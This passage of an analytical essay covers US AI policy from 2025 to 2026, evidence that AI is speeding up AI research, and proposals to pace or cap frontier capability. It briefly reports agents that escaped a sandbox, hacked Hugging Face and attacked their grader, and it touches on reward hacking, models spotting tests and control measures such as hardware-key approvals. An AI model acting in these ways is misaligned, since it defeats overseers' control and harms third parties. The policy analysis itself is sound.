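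The essay suggests that AI may already have reached the slower half. If Hanson's curve is right, AI at that stage can already do more than half of all tasks, so having reached it would be a poor reason to expect little disruption or danger.

The essay also makes an argument about cost, citing an estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute that complying with existing rules costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. Such costs are a reason to oppose a badly designed rule no matter how fast AI improves. As with Dettmers's argument, slower progress would weaken only the case for rules about future AI.

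### Whether the belief changed policy

The administration's policy is hard to attribute to GPT-5, because the AI Action Plan came out on 23 July, two weeks before the launch. The plan called for deregulation and the export of American AI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), published on 30 July by CNAS, a Washington think tank, praised the plan for leaving out AGI.

| Decision | Date | Relation to earlier policy |
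|---|---|---|
| Revoking President Biden's order on safety testing | January 2025 | Before GPT-5 |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Before GPT-5 |
| Allowing Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China | July 2025 | Before GPT-5; reversed a block from April |
| Taking 15% of the revenue from those sales | August 2025 | Set terms for the sales accepted in July |
| Considering sales of a weakened Blackwell chip to China | August 2025 | Went further than the July decision |
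| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | The Action Plan had proposed withholding federal funds from states with burdensome AI laws |

CSET's chronology shows that the H20 reversal came in July, before Sacks's post, and that only the revenue deal followed the post. Heikkilä and colleagues and Obsolete both place the H20 decision after the post, which makes it look like a consequence, but as thezvi points out, the post could not have caused something that happened before it.

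Trump's willingness to consider selling the more powerful Blackwell chips is the best candidate for a real effect, but neither article names an official who cited slower progress as a reason for that or any other decision. The closest evidence is a comment by Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who thought the push to export American AI was "likely due to" a changed belief about a sudden AGI take-off. Krishnan gave a different account that September in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He defined the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, which was already an aim of the July plan.

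Transformer had warned of a less visible effect, in which policymakers would hear that a slowdown was inevitable and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI. It feared that people like Sacks would have "a false sense of security". Krishnan's remark fits the warning, but officials who had left AGI out of their plan in July already felt little urgency. The launch probably made the existing policy easier to defend, and it may have weakened people in Washington who wanted a different one.

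### From Mythos to the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's position shifted in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* names Mythos as the reason officials began to consider reviewing models before release. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. But Mythos may not have been the only cause. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said officials had been working on a related testing framework before Mythos appeared.

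Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May to set up a voluntary review. The White House called off the ceremony about three hors before it was to begin, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to Lawfare, Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order.

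Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. In 2025, Sacks had reassured people that AI was not running away. That reassurance was harder to give by May 2026, but the White House still preferred few rules, now for a different reason. This is further evidence that the apparent plateau had not created that preference.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The test was therefore due almost a year after GPT-5 came out. Companies could choose whether to submit models for review, and Sacks stressed that the order forbade a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*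 (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that supporters of rapid development still dominated the administration. It also questioned why the Treasury would lead the new cybersecurity clearing house while departments with more technical expertise were only consulted.

In September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Two weeks later he signed a voluntary safety accord with leading developers and told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.

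Politics may explain this turn better than any new evidence about AI's limits. Kahn had reported in May that much of Trump's movement favoured regulation, and the midterm elections were a month away. Still, the June order had not restored the Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's order had required developers to share safety test results with the government, whereas PPC Land describes the review that Trump set up as voluntary.

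## Limits on AI that improves AI

In August 2025, Sacks's best evidence against a runaway superintelligence was that no company's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. That claim became harder to make in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that hands a growing share of AI development to its own models. If the trend continues far enough, a model could design and build its successor without human help. Anthropic calls this "not inevitable" but warns that it could happen before most institutions are ready.

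Safety plans depend on having time to test a model, fix the problems found and write rules for the next one. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build its successor. The next models would take six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series would take two years. If some limit kept the build time from falling below six months, testers and legislators would have at least that long for each model. Several proposals from late 2026 would restrict the speed of development in case no such limit exists.

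Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches the threshold when capability rises twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anyone who believes that AI can't double the pace of research should expect Anthropic never to reach it.

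In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous growth. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The main arguments for a limit hold that some step is weak. They describe bottlenecks rather than hard limits on AI's final capability, because they concern how fast AI improves.

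### Scarce compute for experiments

To find out whether an idea improves a model, researchers usually have to train something, and that takes chips. A simple formula shows how a shortage of chips could hold back any number of AI researchers:

Y = (0.5/L + 0.5/K)⁻¹

Y is research output, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. All three start at 1. If L rises to 10 while K stays at 1, Y is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.82. As L grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Unlimited labour therefore only doubles output, because the researchers have too few chips to test their ideas.

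That result depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the formula above. The general version is

Y = (0.5Lᵖ + 0.5Kᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L × K. With compute fixed at 1, the output is as follows:

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
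|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models gave conflicting results. In the baseline model, the elasticity was above 1, meaning that labour and compute were substitutes and a shortage of chips would set no ceiling. In the second model, which allowed for the growing size of leading AI models, the elasticity was below 1.

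The conflict is over how large a model must be to show whether an idea works. If a small one is enough, better algorithms let the same chips run more tests every year. If it must be close to the size of the best models, each test takes more compute as those models grow. Ten years of data from four companies can't settle this, especially since people did nearly all the research in that period.

Davidson, of Forethought, replies to the strongest version of the argument with newer evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Labour had accelerated while the growth of compute had not. Davidson takes this to rule out some economists' view that additional labour makes little difference without additional chips.

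The first row of the table gives a way to check this. Suppose half of past progress came from larger training runs and half from research. Unlimited labour would double only the research half, so the overall pace would rise to 0.5 + 1, or 1.5 times the old one. METR's central estimate is higher than 1.5, but the bottom of its range is not. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing over the period. Even if METR is right, the bottleneck in the second row would be consistent with everything seen so far and still impose a ceiling later. Davidson has always found that kind of bottleneck the most plausible and says the new evidence doesn't rule it out.

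### Diminishing returns

Even with plenty of chips, the loop of AI improving AI could weaken if each improvement made the next one harder to find. The futurist and novelist Naam (2026) argued in September that this is happening, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and argued that even fully autonomous AI researchers would not eliminate the diminishing returns.

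In a simplified version of the loop, one round of research raises capability by ten points, and the better AI then produces further rounds of gains, each *f* times the size of the one before. If *f* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink. Naam's estimate would put *f* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the total gain would level off at between 11.1 and 12.5 points unless people kept adding chips and staff. Naam still expects very rapid progress because people are adding both.

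In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A power curve through those two figures has an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the tokens would yield only 7% more experiments.

But two data points can't show why the curve is so flat. If OpenAI had only 1.6 times as many chips per researcher for experiments, the number of experiments could hardly have risen further, however useful the tokens were. The apparent diminishing returns to AI labour would then be due to a shortage of compute. The count also treats all experiments as equally valuable, although a better researcher may learn more from one well-chosen test than from ten poor ones.

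Code output suggests a stronger effect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

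A curve fitted to past data may also miss a change in what AI can do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches will soon strip them, and its returns will diminish sharply. A taller robot could then pick more apples, but no one could have predicted how many from the first robot's record.

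Naam's argument about large teams of agents also requires a long extrapolation, from a scale of 100 agents to a billion. He finds that parallel agents solve many problems faster but add much less when a problem is too hard for one of them. OpenAI's 10,000-agent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that a large team can sometimes solve a very hard problem, but it doesn't refute him, because 100 agents might have found the same proof more slowly.

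Naam calls his calibration tentative and says he could easily be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. Whitfill and Cunningham, who built their own model of the loop with seven other economists, describe its numbers as a very loose first draft. They consider several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essays, is agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions. He also doubts the answer matters much in practice, since AI is improving so quickly anyway.

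### Slow physical tests

Some research has to wait for physical processes, such as cell growth. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) uses this to argue against a "fast takeoff", in which a superintelligence gains catastrophic power within minutes or a couple of weeks. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, thinks intelligence helps an agent choose what to test but doesn't make the test faster.

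In Luuk's model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share *r* are productive. It picks one and tests it. With probability *b*, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of success on each test is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. An agent with intelligence b1 finds its next success faster than one with intelligence b2 by a factor of

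M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r]

Luuk gives a superintelligence a score of 0.9 and a regular agent 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, M is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If one in 100 is productive, M rises to 8.3, because the regular agent wastes more of its tests. As *r*, the share of productive hypotheses, approaches zero, M approaches 0.9/0.1, so it never exceeds 9 however hard the problem is.

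That ceiling follows from the scale. Since *b* is a probability, it can't be higher than 1, so no agent can score more than ten times as high as one that scores 0.1. If the regular agent scored 0.001 instead, the same superintelligence could be up to 900 times as fast. Luuk did not measure where human scientists belong on the scale, so the figure of 9 doesn't show how far AI could outdo them. In Luuk's simulations, the superintelligence finished up to 82 times as fast as an agent that scored 0.0009.

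The model also leaves out the design of better tests. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Someone who mixes half the samples, tests the mixture and keeps halving the group that contains the contamination needs only ten tests. That fiftyfold gain comes from intelligence, but Luuk's agents can only test one hypothesis at a time, and each test uses the same resources for every agent. Luuk acknowledges that the model omits knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results in new combinations.

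Luuk's better argument is that even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs time to test it. In the simulations, such an agent finished after 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit and after 902 when a test took 100, which is roughly nine tests' worth of time in both cases. If each test were a month-long experiment that depended on the one before, the agent would need about nine months, no matter how much faster it was than a person. Someone who predicts a takeover within days through new biotechnology has to explain how the experiments could finish in time.

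### Restricting control and knowledge first

Luuk concludes that governments should restrict AI systems' control and knowledge before trying to limit their intelligence. Control means the actions a system can take with its current permissions and tools, and knowledge means what it can read without running experiments or breaking into anything. Luuk's recommendations include giving each system only the access it needs, keeping critical information in separate places, and requiring several people or a physical key to approve dangerous actions.

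Mandatory approvals reduce a fast agent's advantage because they add the same delay for everyone. If a person needs 100 days for a job and an AI needs 10, the AI is ten times as fast. With 30 days of approvals, the totals become 130 and 40 days, and the AI is only about three times as fast. In Luuk's simulation of a digital setting, approvals cut the superintelligence's advantage over a regular agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

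Most of these measures are useful even if the formula for M is unsound, because they also protect against careless AI and human criminals. The order of priority is harder to justify, because Luuk's simulations show that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, so limiting it would help too. Luuk answers that nobody could reduce a system's intelligence fast enough during a fast takeoff, and that a slow one would also leave time for other controls to work. But developers can agree on a cap before they train a system, just as they can set up approvals in advance. Luuk's more practical objection is that a cap would make AI less useful, and that a developer who ignored it could start the takeoff instead.

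Keeping knowledge from AI also gets harder once a model has trained on much of the published scientific literature. A developer can filter the training data for its next model, but nobody can remove that knowledge from a model that people have already downloaded.

Luuk accepts that the largest exception is for digital domains, where an AI can run tests at computer speed. For these, Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop" by adding a step that software alone can't complete, such as one that needs a hardware key. This works only if the system can't get around the step, and the agents that escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example of AI getting around a control. Luuk concedes that controls would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw that led to critical authority, but argues that whether a system has such a flaw depends on how people build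 it.

AI research falls largely within the exception, because nearly all of its experiments run on computers. The time and number of chips needed to train a model slow these experiments down, so the argument about slow tests becomes the argument about scarce compute. Physical tests may delay a new drug or weapon by months or years without doing much to delay the AI that designs it.

### The measurement at Anthropic

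Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge how much AI was helping to improve AI mostly from what companies chose to publish. METR then reported on the 11 weeks it had spent inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews and study internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

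The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

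Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That last finding bears most directly on the proposed limits, but outsiders can't check it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

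Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research labour. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Cotra then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Because easy discoveries are made first, Cotra raises the figure to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

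This calculation gives some support to both Naam and his opponents. If doubling the pace takes ten times the labour, returns diminish steeply, as he describes, and AI's contribution will have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. METR's result shows that the feedback loop is strong enough to matter, but not that it can sustain itself.

### Rival readings of the same trend

The boldest reading comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of that scenario. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI so good at research that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

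Davidson concludes more cautiously that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but that it may or may not lead to a self-sustaining loop. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks society can't handle.

One sceptic, nostalgebraist, argues that if AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress on top of the gains from reasoning models, the leading edge of the field should now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace only once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents were still poor. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore come from the same reinforcement learning gains, a year later.

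This is a serious alternative, and METR's published evidence doesn't rule it out. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also redacted. The index may also exaggerate the change, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier.

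Other explanations depend on how the trend line is fitted. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. This fits quite well and leaves less of the speed-up to attribute to AI. dprkay also lists growth in the number of researchers as a possible cause, and notes that one Anthropic researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which the company redacted. Even so, dprkay thinks progress is probably now twice as fast as before, after running at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

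Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's released models could support the idea of a single jump, but argues that its unreleased models rule it out. Including the most recent unreleased model raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The next year should help show which of these accounts is right. If Anthropic gained a one-off benefit from reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising in a straight line, as OpenAI's did after its speed-up. If AI is driving the acceleration and the loop is getting stronger, the line should bend upwards again. A straight line would be harder to interpret, because AI's growing help could also be just offsetting diminishing returns.

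Anthropic can't wait that long to decide whether it has crossed its own threshold. In the documents for its stock market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted assessment and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

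## Proposals in late 2026 to cap how capable AI may become

By the autumn of 2026, some heads of AI companies no longer expected a shortage of data, chips or ideas to slow AI before it became dangerous, and began asking for an imposed limit instead. Some of their employees had already done so in late July, when over 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a stated level of capability comes into existence. Under that definition, pacing could mean anything from a short delay to a permanent ceiling.

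### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thought slowing AI was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes how he changed his mind. On 12 September, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

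Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. This argument assumes only that capability will keep rising for another year, which is much easier to defend than the claim that no hard limit exists.

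Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered current models worth studying, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, recalls that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the plan within hours and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

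### The White House accord and The Curve

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

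The accord does not cap capability. AI executives, officials and researchers discussed a cap the following weekend in Berkeley at The Curve, an annual conference. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that several speakers said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent a future system could become. Depending on where developers set the limit, it could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The speakers gave few details, and the conference's rules prevented Newton from naming them.

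Newton suggested ways to cap AI capability, such as restricting the use of leading models for AI research or limiting how many copies of itself a system may run. But nobody yet has the means to enforce such rules. No single company or country could impose them on the rest, and the American government opposed them.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, when OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using them to set a cap. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central paragraph of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki predicts that further transformative abilities will appear once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

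Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 in effect gives the right token a probability of 50%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o. At the rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI's loss would cross the window in only about seven weeks, so developers would have to agree on the limit well before any model got there.

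Pachocki didn't say the first limit should be at 0.7. According to Davidmanheim, three people who defended the idea online soon told critics that it was not a specific proposal.

### The essays of 30 November

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

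Under the proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods improved and as human abilities grew. The second condition is hard to apply. If a person's abilities include what they can do with AI, every better model makes people more capable, and the limits could rise without anyone having made AI safer.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what Altman and Brockman had offered so far, because they had not specified what condition developers must meet before the cap rises or who would judge whether they had met it. But the criticism is too harsh for movable caps in general, since a cap that rises only when developers meet a demanding condition can still stop them for years.

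On the same day, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a "speed limit" that would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic would start with 14 days as an experiment. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved.

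| Proposal | What it would limit | What would allow more | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successor | The passing of 60 to 90 days | A law |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deployment of more capable models | Matching gains in safety and security | A law |
| Pachocki's common limits | Pretraining loss and other measures | A milestone in monitoring AI | The first limit, an adjudicator and a timetable |
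| Altman and Brockman's limits | Capability relative to people | Proof of sufficient safeguards | The first limit, someone to check compliance and a penalty |

A waiting period sets a minimum time between model generations, which matters most if AI would otherwise make that time very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of recursive self-improvement. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because people could keep doing research with older models.

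### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

A cap on loss, unlike the compute thresholds in existing law, would still apply if a developer trained an equally good model with less compute. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus makes this point in comments quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. Loss also has no maximum score for models to reach, unlike most tests, although nobody knows how low it can go.

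Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Japanese site that published oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises all three objections and gives the figures behind the first. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

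| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller difference of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

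Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it. Companies that cheat on tests usually do so to look better, but under a cap based on loss they would want to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite.

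A subtler trick would be to train a model to reserve 10% of its probability for meaningless tokens. Each correct token would then get only 90% of the probability it would otherwise have had, which would raise the loss by 0.105, almost four times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The developer could restore the model's full ability by blocking the meaningless tokens when people used it.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious cheating if they read the training code and data, or trained the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about borderline cases, such as a company switching from next-token prediction to a different training objective. Davidmanheim still considers loss harder to game than most alternatives.

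Even when loss is reported honestly, ranking models by it can put a less accurate model first. Suppose two models answer ten questions that each have two options. One gives the right option a probability of 51% every time, so it always picks the correct answer, and its loss is 0.67. The other gives the right option 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result about a class of transformers. If such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, it must get another sequence wrong despite very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text.

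Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be a riskier way to improve a model. A model rewarded for results can learn to get the reward without doing the work, much as the agents in the July incident targeted their grader. Lorica notes Anthropic's further concern that developers could spend the time under the cap finding better training methods to use when it rises.

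Pachocki had partly anticipated these objections. Larsen and colleagues report that he named the neglect of later training as a weakness, and his proposal refers to "other measurements" as well as perplexity. Kaplan wants those measurements to have a larger role. According to oaoage, Anthropic favours tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

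### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A common limit also requires a common scale, but OpenAI and Anthropic use different test material and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

If a model's total loss on a passage is 90 and the developer divides the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. Dividing the same passage into 130 tokens lowers the loss per token to 0.69, inside Pachocki's window, although the model is no better at predicting the text. A limit that doesn't adjust for token count would therefore stop Anthropic before OpenAI, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike it. But Kaplan's first objection doesn't depend on this, because OpenAI's own models illustrate it.

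Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set for all the companies. The test set would have to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it or deliberately make its model do badly on it.

### Caps on compute and delays in deployment

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the work that produces more capable models instead of measuring the models. Each company would log what its chips were doing, an auditor would check the log, and the company would publish the share of compute that went to capability research. They argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to hide things.

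Someone must decide which work counts as capability research. A tool built to find faults in a model may also help make the model more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and would rather count too much than too little. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would leave no spare compute for safety research or customers.

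A cap on the share of compute also leaves the amount free to grow. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share going to capability research falls from 66% to 20%, a 3.3-fold cut. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, its capability research would have as much compute as before the cut in about ten months. Its compute would then keep growing, about ten months behind where it would have been without the rule.

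Every kind of cap leaves something unused that could cause a sudden jump in capability later, which writers on the subject call an overhang. Under a cap on loss, developers accumulate better algorithms. If these improve efficiency sixfold a year, a developer released from the cap after a year could immediately train a model that would have needed six times the compute when the cap began. A cap on the share of compute leaves chips that a company could switch back to capability research, and a deployment delay leaves a finished model that the company could start using at any time.

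In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, followed by deployment delays, mainly because a cap on models lets unused algorithms accumulate, which someone could steal. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other measures but would still welcome a cap on loss. They argue that such an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that raising the cap gradually would reduce the jump in capability.

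### The case against any cap

A cap on intelligence assumes that it is sensible to measure intelligence on one scale. Anthropic's index uses item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In a common version of that theory, the probability that a model passes a test question is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a model answers a question correctly 88% of the time when its capability is two points above the question's difficulty, and 12% of the time when it is two points below.

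Each model has only one value of C in this formula, whether the question is about biology or programming. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at biology may therefore get the same score as a model with the opposite strengths, though a regulator worried about pathogens should treat the two very differently. Scores on different tests have tended to rise together, so a single index is useful for following general progress, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing. Loss has the same weakness. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

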